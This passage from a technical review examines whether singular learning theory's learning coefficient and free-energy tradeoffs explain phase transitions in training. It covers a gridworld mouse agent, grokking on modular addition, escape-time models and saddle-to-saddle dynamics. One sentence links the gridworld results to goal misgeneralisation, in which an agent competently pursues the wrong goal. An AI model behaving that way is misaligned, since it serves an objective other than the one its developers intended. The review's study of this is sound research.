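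The main test used 25 random seeds with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. These settings were chosen because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. The runs typically paused at two suboptimal policies before reaching the optimal one. The returns in the table are calculated for exact versions of the three policies, assuming episodes are long enough for the mouse to arrive.

| Phase | Policy | Average return | Mean LLC (standard deviation) |
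|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability | 0.35 | 28.4 (5.7) |
| 2 | Take a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 0.49 | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Take a shortest path to the cheese | 0.86 | 329 (85) |

The estimated LLC rose rapidly at each transition while the regret fell, as Elliott and colleagues had predicted. They relate this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. If one of their runs had stopped at step 2,000, the mouse would have gone to the corner wherever the cheese was.

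In the second half of phase 3, the LLC gradually fell in every run, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent finding simpler representations of the same policy. The overall size of the weights increased throughout training, so the fall does not come from shrinking weights.

Two checks suggest that the LLC estimate is not just the regret in another form. In the 23 runs with all three phases, a test clearly ruled out a straight-line relationship between the phases' average LLC and average regret (p ≈ 0.0001). The second check estimated the LLC using only grids with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret. The transition between them often still appeared as a spike or a change of slope, though these estimates were much noisier.

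The sampling scale is again a concern. Elliott and colleagues used nβ = 1,000, so an LLC estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies had an average return 0.33 lower than the trained policy. That is more than a third of the best possible return, 0.86, so the sampler was far from the minimum. In phase 1, the sampled policies lost only 0.03 out of 0.35. A good policy is thus much easier to damage than a crude one, which fits an intuitive idea of complexity, but the LLC estimates are unlikely to be accurate values of λ. A policy with a higher return also has more to lose, which may explain part of the rise in the estimates.

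### What the formula gives for the grid

Elliott and colleagues did not calculate critical sample sizes. Taking the table's LLC estimates at face value and ignoring the constants, the formula gives these crossings:

| Crossing | Critical number of trajectories |
|---|---|
| Phase 2 overtakes phase 1 | 6,100 |
| Phase 3 overtakes phase 1 | 5,000 |
| Phase 3 overtakes phase 2 | 4,600 |

Phase 2 therefore lies above the convex hull. The posterior should switch directly from phase 1 to phase 3 at about 5,000 trajectories, where the free energy of phase 2 is almost 140 higher than that of either. In training, however, at least 23 of the 25 runs went through phase 2 and typically stayed there for a long time.

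This does not refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which requires only that each pair of phases cross somewhere. With learning coefficients in the hundreds, the neglected constants could also be large enough to bring phase 2 below the hull. But based on the available numbers, the posterior does not explain why the agent spends so long heading for the corner.

The effect of α gives a second comparison. Elliott and colleagues trained networks at twelve combinations of α and γ and found that the step at which phase 2 begins is close to

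−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

with a relative error of at most 9 percent. At γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 delays the transition from about step 850 to step 990. The free energy formula points the other way. When the cheese is away from the corner more often, phase 2 gains more over phase 1, and the gap in return grows from 0.116 to 0.139. If the learning coefficients stay the same, the crossing should come about a fifth earlier.

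The theory predicts the effect of the discount factor more accurately. With a higher γ, the agent loses less reward by wandering, so phase 1 should last longer, and it did. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, the networks skipped phase 2.

### Explaining transitions after the event

None of the three studies sampled the global posterior, so they don't show whether it would go through the same transitions as training. The results support the claim that estimated complexity often rises when a network acquires a new ability, but they are much weaker evidence that a Bayesian tradeoff determines when this happens.

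In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues also criticize the evidence from the LLC as largely retrospective, because researchers detect a transition after training and then match it to a known event. They write that nobody had yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred. The criticism applies to the formula for the start of phase 2, because Elliott and colleagues fitted its three coefficients to finished runs, and the formula contains neither the regret of the phases nor their LLC.

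The criticism applies less to the direction of the changes. Elliott and colleagues derived from the theory that the LLC should rise as regret falls, a prediction that the runs could have disproved. Carroll and colleagues also had reason to expect the LLC of dMMSE to grow with M. But neither group predicted when a transition would happen or which network would have one.

Other methods can make such forecasts for some abilities. Barez and colleagues describe one that fine-tunes small models on a task, measures how much earlier the ability then appears, and extrapolates to ordinary training. It predicts whether models trained with up to four times as much compute will have the ability.

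The regression task would be a good place to try the same with the LLC. One could estimate the loss and LLC of both solutions at a few values of M and, before training a network with different noise or input dimension, predict the range of M in which it will pass through ridge regression.

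## Grokking, where complexity may fall

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training data early, performs badly on other data for a long time, and then abruptly improves. The usual example is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers a and b below a prime p and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 53 there are 2,809 pairs. A network trained on 1,123 of them may soon get all of those right while doing no better than chance on the rest, and only much later get the rest right too. According to Kozyrev's *How to explain grokking* (2024), memorising took about a thousand steps in the original experiments and generalising took about a million.

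Grokking doesn't fit internal model selection easily. The dataset stays the same throughout, so the sample size never crosses a critical value. The training loss is already near zero when the delay before generalization begins, so a more complex solution could reduce it only slightly. The later solution may also have the lower LLC, whereas in the theory the LLC normally rises as the loss falls.

### Two solutions with the same training loss

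For a memorising phase m and a generalising phase g with equal loss, the log-odds in favour of g reduce to

(λ_m − λ_g) log n + (c_m − c_g).

When two phases are equally accurate, the one with the lower λ becomes more favoured as n grows, and the two can tie only if the other has the lower constant. For example, if λ_g is 10 lower than λ_m and c_m is 50 lower than c_g, the phases tie at n = e^5, or about 148. The expression gives no estimate of how long a network takes to get from m to g.

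The losses are equal only on the training pairs. Over all pairs, the memorising solution is badly wrong. Chen and colleagues define phases by the population loss, and by that measure g has the lower loss as well as the lower λ. Unless the constants favour m strongly enough, grokking would then be a counterexample to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. (A memorising solution also depends on which pairs are in the sample, so it is hard to treat as a fixed phase at all.)

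Comparing the two at equal loss requires treating the training set as the whole population. Then n sets how heavily the posterior weights a fixed loss, as nβ does in a tempered posterior, and no longer counts distinct examples.

### Formulas for a quadratic network

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues take this fixed-data view in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They treat two questions separately. They use the LLC to determine which solution the posterior prefers, and only experiments to study when SGD moves between solutions.

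Their network has K hidden neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. Output k is

f_k(x) = Σ_j v_kj (w_j·x)²,

where x has 2p entries, all zero except for a one that marks a and a one that marks b. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the function unchanged, so each neuron contributes 3p − 1 directions that matter. For a generalising solution with all its neurons in general position, these directions add up to λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

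For the memorising solution, the hidden weights are assumed to stay at their random initial values while only the output weights are trained. The hidden neurons then act as K fixed features, and λ is p/2 times the number of linearly independent features. The table gives the results for p = 53 and K = 1,024.

| Solution | LLC formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, hidden weights frozen | Between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 | 2,783 to 27,136 |
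| Generalising, all neurons distinct | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Generalising, K_eff distinct neurons | K_eff(3p − 1)/2 | 79 per neuron |

Taken at face value, these formulas give the generalising solution a higher LLC than the memorising one, the opposite of what the paper's account of grokking requires. The upper memorising value applies here, because 1,024 random features of this kind are almost surely independent on the 2,809 pairs. The generalising solution has an LLC below that value only if it uses at most 343 distinct neurons, about a third of the total. Cullen and colleagues allow for a smaller effective number of neurons but do not report measuring it.

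The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula leaves out every direction in which the hidden weights could move. Including them can only raise that LLC. The generalising formula overcounts at this size. There are 2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each, so at most 148,877 independent directions can affect the predictions, but the formula counts 161,792. It includes every change in the underlying quadratic functions, even though some of these changes have no effect on the outputs for inputs with only two ones. The authors describe their result as a generic reference value that trained networks may fall below.

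### The measured curves

The experiments give better evidence for a fall in complexity. Cullen and colleagues trained the network with p = 53 and K = 1,024 from 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak and then declined as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The pattern held for other values of p, widths and training settings.

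Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) had already estimated learning coefficients for this task in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. One reader of their post could not tell from the curve where generalisation began, and suggested that the falling training loss might explain the rise in the coefficient. The same explanation may well apply to the rise in the newer curves, but it is less likely to explain the decline, which comes after the network has fitted the training data.

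The trace of the matrix of second derivatives, an ordinary measure of curvature, peaked before generalisation and then fell, like the LLC. The two measures diverged only after validation accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise.

The sizes of the estimates don't show which formula is right, because changing the sampler's settings changed them by orders of magnitude. With fixed settings, the final LLC grew linearly with both p and K, which is consistent with the generalising formula but also with pK/2, the upper memorising value.

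Larger learning rates shortened the delay and lowered the peak LLC. Cullen and colleagues suggest that larger steps steer training away from complex solutions, but they call this an interpretation and do not derive it from the theory.

### Predicting the waiting time

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), Lakkapragada proposed that the logarithm of the time between memorising and generalising depends linearly on the difference in free energy between the two solutions. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, under which reaction times grow exponentially with the activation energy divided by the temperature.

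To test this, Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on modular addition with p = 53. Only 168 grokked. Among those, the fitted line sloped downwards, but the relationship was weak. Lakkapragada considers the slope consistent with the hypothesis, but the signs in the paper conflict. The paper defines the difference as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which should be positive if free energy falls, yet it treats the difference as negative. The printed equation also implies an upward slope. It is therefore unclear whether larger drops went with longer or shorter waits. Leaving out the other 332 networks may also have removed the longest waits from the data.

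A second test used transitions in 60 toy models of superposition. This time the line sloped upwards, but it had sloped downwards under a simpler method of detecting transitions. Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

A larger and cleaner version of these experiments would still measure the wrong quantity. Suppose that noise pushes a particle around in a potential U, and that the particle starts in a well with its bottom at x_m, next to a barrier with its top at x_u. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the mean escape time as

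T ≈ 2π √(U″(x_m)/|U″(x_u)|) · τ · exp(β[U(x_u) − U(x_m)]),

where τ is the time the particle takes to settle in the well and β is the inverse temperature. The exponent contains the height of the barrier above the starting well, and the depth of the well on the other side does not appear. If β times the barrier height is 10, the exponential factor is about 22,000 whether the second well is slightly deeper than the first or vastly deeper. The difference between the wells determines how much longer the return journey takes, and so how much time the particle spends in each well in the long run. Graphite has a lower free energy than diamond at ordinary pressure, and diamonds still last.

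With many parameters, the relevant barrier is in free energy. Kozyrev models grokking as an entropy-driven reaction between two states of equal loss, with a rate that depends on the free energy of the transition state minus that of the initial state. A narrow passage between two regions of zero training loss could therefore cause a long delay even if the loss never rises along the way. The LLCs of the two solutions measure the room around each solution but not the width of the passage. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

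In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) kept the barrier fixed and varied the noise. They used a three-layer linear network with 170 weights, two features to learn, and enough weight decay to make a solution with only one feature a local minimum. The network learned both features in about 10 epochs from a random start, but took about 5,500 when it started at the one-feature minimum.

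Ersoy and Wiesner then varied the learning rate at a fixed batch size. The logarithm of the escape time was close to linear in one over the learning rate (R² = 0.991), as the Arrhenius law predicts if the temperature is proportional to the learning rate. Lower learning rates also slow all other movement, so part of the increase in escape time would occur without a barrier. The slope implied a barrier of 0.15, which is 50 times the height of the lowest path between the two solutions. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in parameter space. If they are right, even the exact height of the lowest path would have predicted the escape time poorly.

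The same setup with only 25 training examples produced a grokking curve, in which test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. Here the network went from one feature to two, so delayed generalisation does not require a fall in complexity.

Ordinary grokking may not involve a barrier. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) estimated how many parameter settings a transformer has at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They report no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising on arithmetic tasks. They compare memorisation to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, and generalisation to the slow relaxation that follows. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes the resulting puzzle of why typical training stays among memorising states for a long time even though generalising states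 are accessible and statistically favoured. If the delay is a slow relaxation of this kind, it cannot be predicted from the height of a barrier.

### Grokking without training time

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) remove training time as a variable by training networks with noisy gradient descent until the distribution of weights stops changing. The resulting weights are samples from a posterior. Rubin et al. study how this posterior depends on the noise variance σ², the number of examples n and the number of hidden neurons N.

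In their main model, a teacher labels each input x using a single direction w*. The label is w*·x plus a smaller cubic function of w*·x, and a student with one hidden layer has to learn both parts. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden neuron's weights and w*. As in other calculations of sharp transitions, they let the data, the input dimension and the network grow together. The outcome then depends on one combination,

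u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN),

where d is the input dimension and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. Doubling the number of examples has the same effect on u as halving the noise variance, and doubling the number of neurons halves u.

For small u, the posterior for each neuron has a single peak at zero overlap. At a critical value of u, about 30.2 in the example, two peaks near 1 and −1 become as high as the one at zero. Some neurons then align with the teacher while the rest remain near zero, as droplets coexist with vapour. With still more data, all the neurons align. The transition is first-order because the new peaks are already far from zero when they begin to hold appreciable probability.

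Rubin and colleagues checked this with 200 networks, starting from 700 neurons, 3,000 examples and 150 input dimensions. For these settings, u reaches 30.2 at σ² ≈ 0.18. As they scaled the model up, how well the networks learned the cubic part changed more sharply near that value. A method with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues also predict a first-order transition for modular addition, using a network with squared activations like the one Cullen and colleagues study.

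This is close to ordinary internal model selection, since more data favours neurons that fit better but are rarer under the prior. The theory explains less about the delay, because it replaces the training set with an average over all inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance. A network could plausibly stay at the old peak after a new one has overtaken it, but they do not calculate for how long.

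Zhang, Shang and colleagues found no entropy barrier, which they present as a challenge to this first-order account. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because one group measures overlaps of single neurons and the other measures training loss and test accuracy. A barrier visible along one quantity can be absent along another, even for the same states.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether grokking becomes a sharp transition as the task grows. They trained the same small transformer on modular addition for many primes p and many training fractions, with 50 seeds each, and measured how concentrated the variation in its internal representation was in five directions. The change became steeper for larger p. The curves of a second statistic for different p crossed where the network trained on about 40 percent of the pairs,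 as expected for a sharp transition. The peak variation between seeds kept growing with p instead of levelling off, which favours a transition over a smooth crossover.

The order of the transition remains open. Results for the two largest primes showed a sign of a first-order transition. If two phases coexist, though, the seeds should split into two groups, and they did not. Bi and colleagues measured late in training, so their results show how the outcome depends on the amount of data, not how long a network takes to reach it.

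## Why simple structure would be learned first

Apart from grokking, most of the training runs described so far went from simple solutions to more complex ones. Internal model selection offers an explanation. In this account, the order depends on how much each piece of structure reduces the loss per unit it adds to the learning coefficient, so the simplest structure need not come first.

Suppose a feature lowers the loss by δ and raises λ by κ. If the constants are equal, the feature lowers the free energy once n/log n exceeds κ/δ. If the savings and costs of different features simply add up, the posterior acquires the features in decreasing order of δ/κ, which is the convex-hull rule applied to features. Here are three invented ones:

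| Feature | Loss saved (δ) | λ added (κ) | δ/κ | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 10 | 0.020 | 282 |
| B | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 647 |
| C, if A is present | 0.03 | 2 | 0.015 | 399 |

B is the simplest feature but comes last because it reduces the loss so little. C works on the output of A and doesn't reduce the loss without it, so the posterior acquires C only after A, even though C is much simpler. If C reduced the loss by 0.06 instead, its ratio would be better than A's, and the posterior would acquire both together at about n = 256. The two kinds of attention head in an induction circuit might be a pair like this.

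*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar prediction without singular learning theory. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of a hypothesis plus the length of the data encoded with its help. It predicts that, with more data, a network abandons a simple shortcut for a complex feature only when the complex feature shortens the encoded data by more than it lengthens the hypothesis. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks used changed in the same order as those of an optimal compressor. This supports the tradeoff as the amount of data varies, but the paper measures complexity by description length instead of λ. A forum post, *the memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, uses a measure closer to λ. It treats a learning coefficient at a given precision as the "circuit efficiency"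 of a network's components and orders the components by it.

### Adding one rank at a time

The added complexity and the improvement in fit are easy to calculate for linear regression. Let y = Mx plus noise of variance one, where M is a p-by-q matrix and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one. M is a sum of rank-one components whose strengths are its singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ ….

Now treat each rank as a separate candidate model. The best matrix of rank r keeps the r strongest components, and its excess loss is half the sum of the squares of the other singular values. The matrices of rank r form a set of dimension r(p + q − r), and λ is half of that. So component i saves s_i²/2 and adds (p + q − 2i + 1)/2 to λ. For five outputs, three inputs and singular values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives:

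| Component | Loss saved | λ added | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.180 | 3.5 | 87 |
| Second | 0.045 | 2.5 | 321 |
| Third | 0.005 | 1.5 | 2,326 |

Components enter in order of their singular values, largest first. Later components add less complexity because their directions have to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. If the second singular value is more than about 85 percent of the first, the second component reduces the error more relative to the complexity it adds than the first does, and the preferred rank goes straight from zero to two.

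The formula also makes λ a quadratic function of rank. Lakkapragada plotted the estimated LLC of trained networks against their rank and fitted a quadratic curve.

### Why this is only an analogy inside one network

A linear network with three hidden units can represent all of these candidates, but they are not separate phases of that network. At the rank-one solution, adding a little of the second component lowers the loss, so the solution is a saddle point. The values in the table are for models that can't represent higher ranks, so they don't apply to a wider network.

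One possible fix is to change the loss. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* suggests that LLC estimates describe an effective loss, which includes only the patterns the network has already learned. A parameter could then be a local minimum of the effective loss without being a local minimum of the real loss.

In the regression example, this means deleting the unlearned components from M. For such a network with three hidden units, Drton and Plummer give learning coefficients that rise from 4.5 at rank 0 to 7.5 at rank 3. Each component adds 1 to λ, instead of 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The components are still learned in the same order, and λ still rises as the loss falls.

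It is unclear how far this repair extends to real networks. The paper proves a bound on how much the LLC estimate changes when small patterns are removed from the data, but the bound holds only if the loss is fairly smooth. At the settings used for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the largest curvature would have to be below 30. No estimate of this curvature was available for large transformers, and the paper cites 150 for a much smaller image network.

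### The account from gradient dynamics

A rival explanation relies on training dynamics instead of a Bayesian posterior. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that the loss of a two-layer linear network has one global minimum, up to symmetry, and a hierarchy of saddle points at which the network has learned only some of the components. In 2013, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training dynamics exactly for networks whose layers start out suitably aligned. Each component is learned along its own S-shaped curve, and the strongest components are learned first. In 2021, Jacot and colleagues described how networks with very small initial weights move from one saddle point to the next, gaining one rank each time, and called this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

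Simple structure would be learned first because components grow exponentially while they are near zero. A component of strength s grows at a rate proportional to s, so a small difference in rate becomes a large difference in size. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) reports that the network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial scale, then moves to the next in a time that does not depend on that scale.

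These results describe gradient descent without noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added the noise of small batches. For a network with L layers, they find that the gradient changes the learned strength w of a component at the rate

L · w^(2−2/L) · (s − w).

The noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned it, and vanishes afterwards if the labels are noiseless. In experiments with six-layer networks, SGD learned five singular values in the same order as plain gradient descent, but more slowly. The derivation assumes that the layers stay balanced and aligned, but the experiments gave qualitatively similar results without this assumption.

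Training without noise learns structure in the same order as SGD, which is a problem for any explanation that treats SGD as a sampler. If the order came from random exploration of a larger volume, removing the noise should change it.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz extended the idea beyond linear networks in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023). They measure how hierarchical a function is by its "leap". If the function is written as a sum of products of inputs and the products are added one at a time, the leap is the largest number of new inputs that any step introduces, using the order that makes this number smallest. The function x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 has leap 1, whereas x_1x_2x_3 alone has leap 3. They conjecture that, with d inputs, training time grows roughly like d² for a leap of 1 or 2 and like d^leap for larger leaps. They prove a version of this for certain functions and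 two-layer networks.

With 100 inputs, gradient descent would take on the order of 10,000 steps to learn the longer function and a million to learn the shorter one. The longer function has two more terms, but it is much faster to learn because each term helps gradient descent find the next.

### Extensions to other architectures

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a common explanation for the simplicity bias in fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. "Simple" here means expressible with few units, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

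Any critical point of a narrow network is also a critical point of a wider one. For example, copying a neuron and splitting its output weight between the two copies gives a critical point of the wider network. The best solution with one unit therefore reappears in a larger network, usually as a saddle. A network that behaves like a narrower one also continues to do so under noiseless gradient descent. Two identical neurons receive identical gradients, so they stay identical.

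In two-layer linear networks, training comes close to these special configurations because the strongest component grows faster than the others. If the initial weights have size 0.0001 and the top two singular values are 0.6 and 0.3, the weights along weaker directions are still only about 0.01 when the first component reaches normal size.

In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, the head with the largest initial weights outgrows the others instead. A simple version of the equation for this growth is dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has only reached about 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

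Simulations confirmed predictions based on this difference. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened the plateaus by narrowing the gaps between initial values, while widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the singular values equal removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the later plateaus in self-attention. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus in both.

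Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics only for two-layer networks, and they expect that tanh networks generally do not go from saddle to saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the first escape from the saddle at the origin. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so deeper layers are closer to rank one. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) also attributes learning transitions to saddles. In networks trained on handwritten digits, it reports saddles between models that encode different sets of digits.

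### Where the two accounts disagree

For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, both accounts predict that a linear network learns components in the order of their singular values, so we can't use this order to determine which account is right. Their predictions differ in other cases.

The length of the first plateau depends on initial scale. In a four-layer linear network, Corlouer and colleagues' equation implies that reducing a component's initial strength from 10^−4 to 10^−6 makes the plateau ten times longer. In a two-layer network with s = 1, the same reduction makes it only about 1.5 times longer. The free energy formula doesn't depend on initial scale, except perhaps through the prior.

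If SGD acted as a tempered posterior, a higher learning rate would reduce the effective sample size, and weak components might never appear. In Corlouer and colleagues' continuous-time theory, however, the network eventually learns every component exactly at any learning rate, as long as the labels are noiseless.

Rare features can reverse the order. Suppose a linear network has two inputs, each 0 or 1 but never both 1, and each determines its own output. If an input is 1 in a fraction p of examples and its true weight is m, learning it reduces the loss by pm²/2. But its learned weight a grows at the rate 2pa(m − a), so the learning time is proportional to 1/(pm), up to a logarithmic factor. In the table, each feature adds 1 to λ and training starts from a = 0.0001.

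| | Common but weak | Rare but strong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples (p) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| True weight (m) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loss saved | 0.0025 | 0.0045 |
| Critical sample size | 3,232 | 1,646 |
| Time to learn half the weight | 69 | 133 |

The posterior should acquire the rare feature first, whereas gradient descent should acquire the common one first. If the rare feature were also simpler, its critical sample size would be even smaller, but the training time would not change because it doesn't depend on λ.

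A network this small would be easy to train and sample. In a larger network, LLC estimates might miss the rare feature. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* notes that rarer word pairs contribute to an estimate only when the sampler uses a higher inverse temperature.

Parity functions show a much larger gap. A k-parity depends on whether an odd number of k particular input bits are 1. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites earlier work in which standard networks learned such functions in about d^O(k) iterations, where d is the number of bits. With 100 bits and k = 5, gradient descent might need something like 10^10 steps. There are about 75 million possible sets of five bits, and each noiseless example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so a learner that could check every set would need only around 30 examples. That learner is not the network's own posterior, but the example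 shows that training can be slow to find a function that is short to describe and greatly reduces the loss.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment designed to distinguish the two accounts. Two earlier results favour gradient dynamics, but neither is conclusive because unknown constants affect both comparisons. In the toy model of superposition, going from the 5-gon to either the 6-gon or the 5⁺-gon adds 1.5 to λ. Going to the 6-gon reduces the loss three times as much, yet Chen and colleagues saw only the transition to the 5⁺-gon in training. The mouse in the grid spent a long time following a policy that, on the estimated values, should never dominate the posterior.

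The two accounts may also be compatible. The shape of the loss near a critical point affects how training moves through that region, so λ could influence training even if training does not sample from the posterior. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some "as-yet-unknown principle" of this kind governs training, and that the loss and the LLC are central to it.

### Simple for a particular architecture

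*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that research on simplicity in neural networks uses several nonequivalent definitions. Some count units, and others measure how rapidly a function oscillates. Lau and colleagues' lookup-table example showed that the learning coefficient depends on the parametrisation, so the same function can be simple for one architecture and complex for another.

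A convolutional layer with three shared weights can shift a list of 100 numbers by one place, and its learning coefficient is 3/2. A fully connected linear layer can do the same, but it is a regular model with 10,000 weights, so its learning coefficient is 5,000. The coefficient is also 5,000 if the target is a matrix of 10,000 random numbers, so the two targets are equally complex for the fully connected layer, even though a programmer could describe the shift in one line and would need a long list for the random matrix.

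This is why Carroll and colleagues could estimate an LLC only for trained transformers, not for the ridge regression formula itself. A different transformer might have given a different estimate.

There may still be a connection with description length. The early proof sketch *proof idea slt to ait* proposes that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks is equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more prior weight. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) develops the connection and derives an upper bound on prediction error that also holds for data from a different distribution. Even if the equivalence holds, the shortest program would not necessarily be the simplest one for a network. A few lines of code can compute the trillionth digit of π, but a network that can't run them in its available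 steps would have to store the digit.
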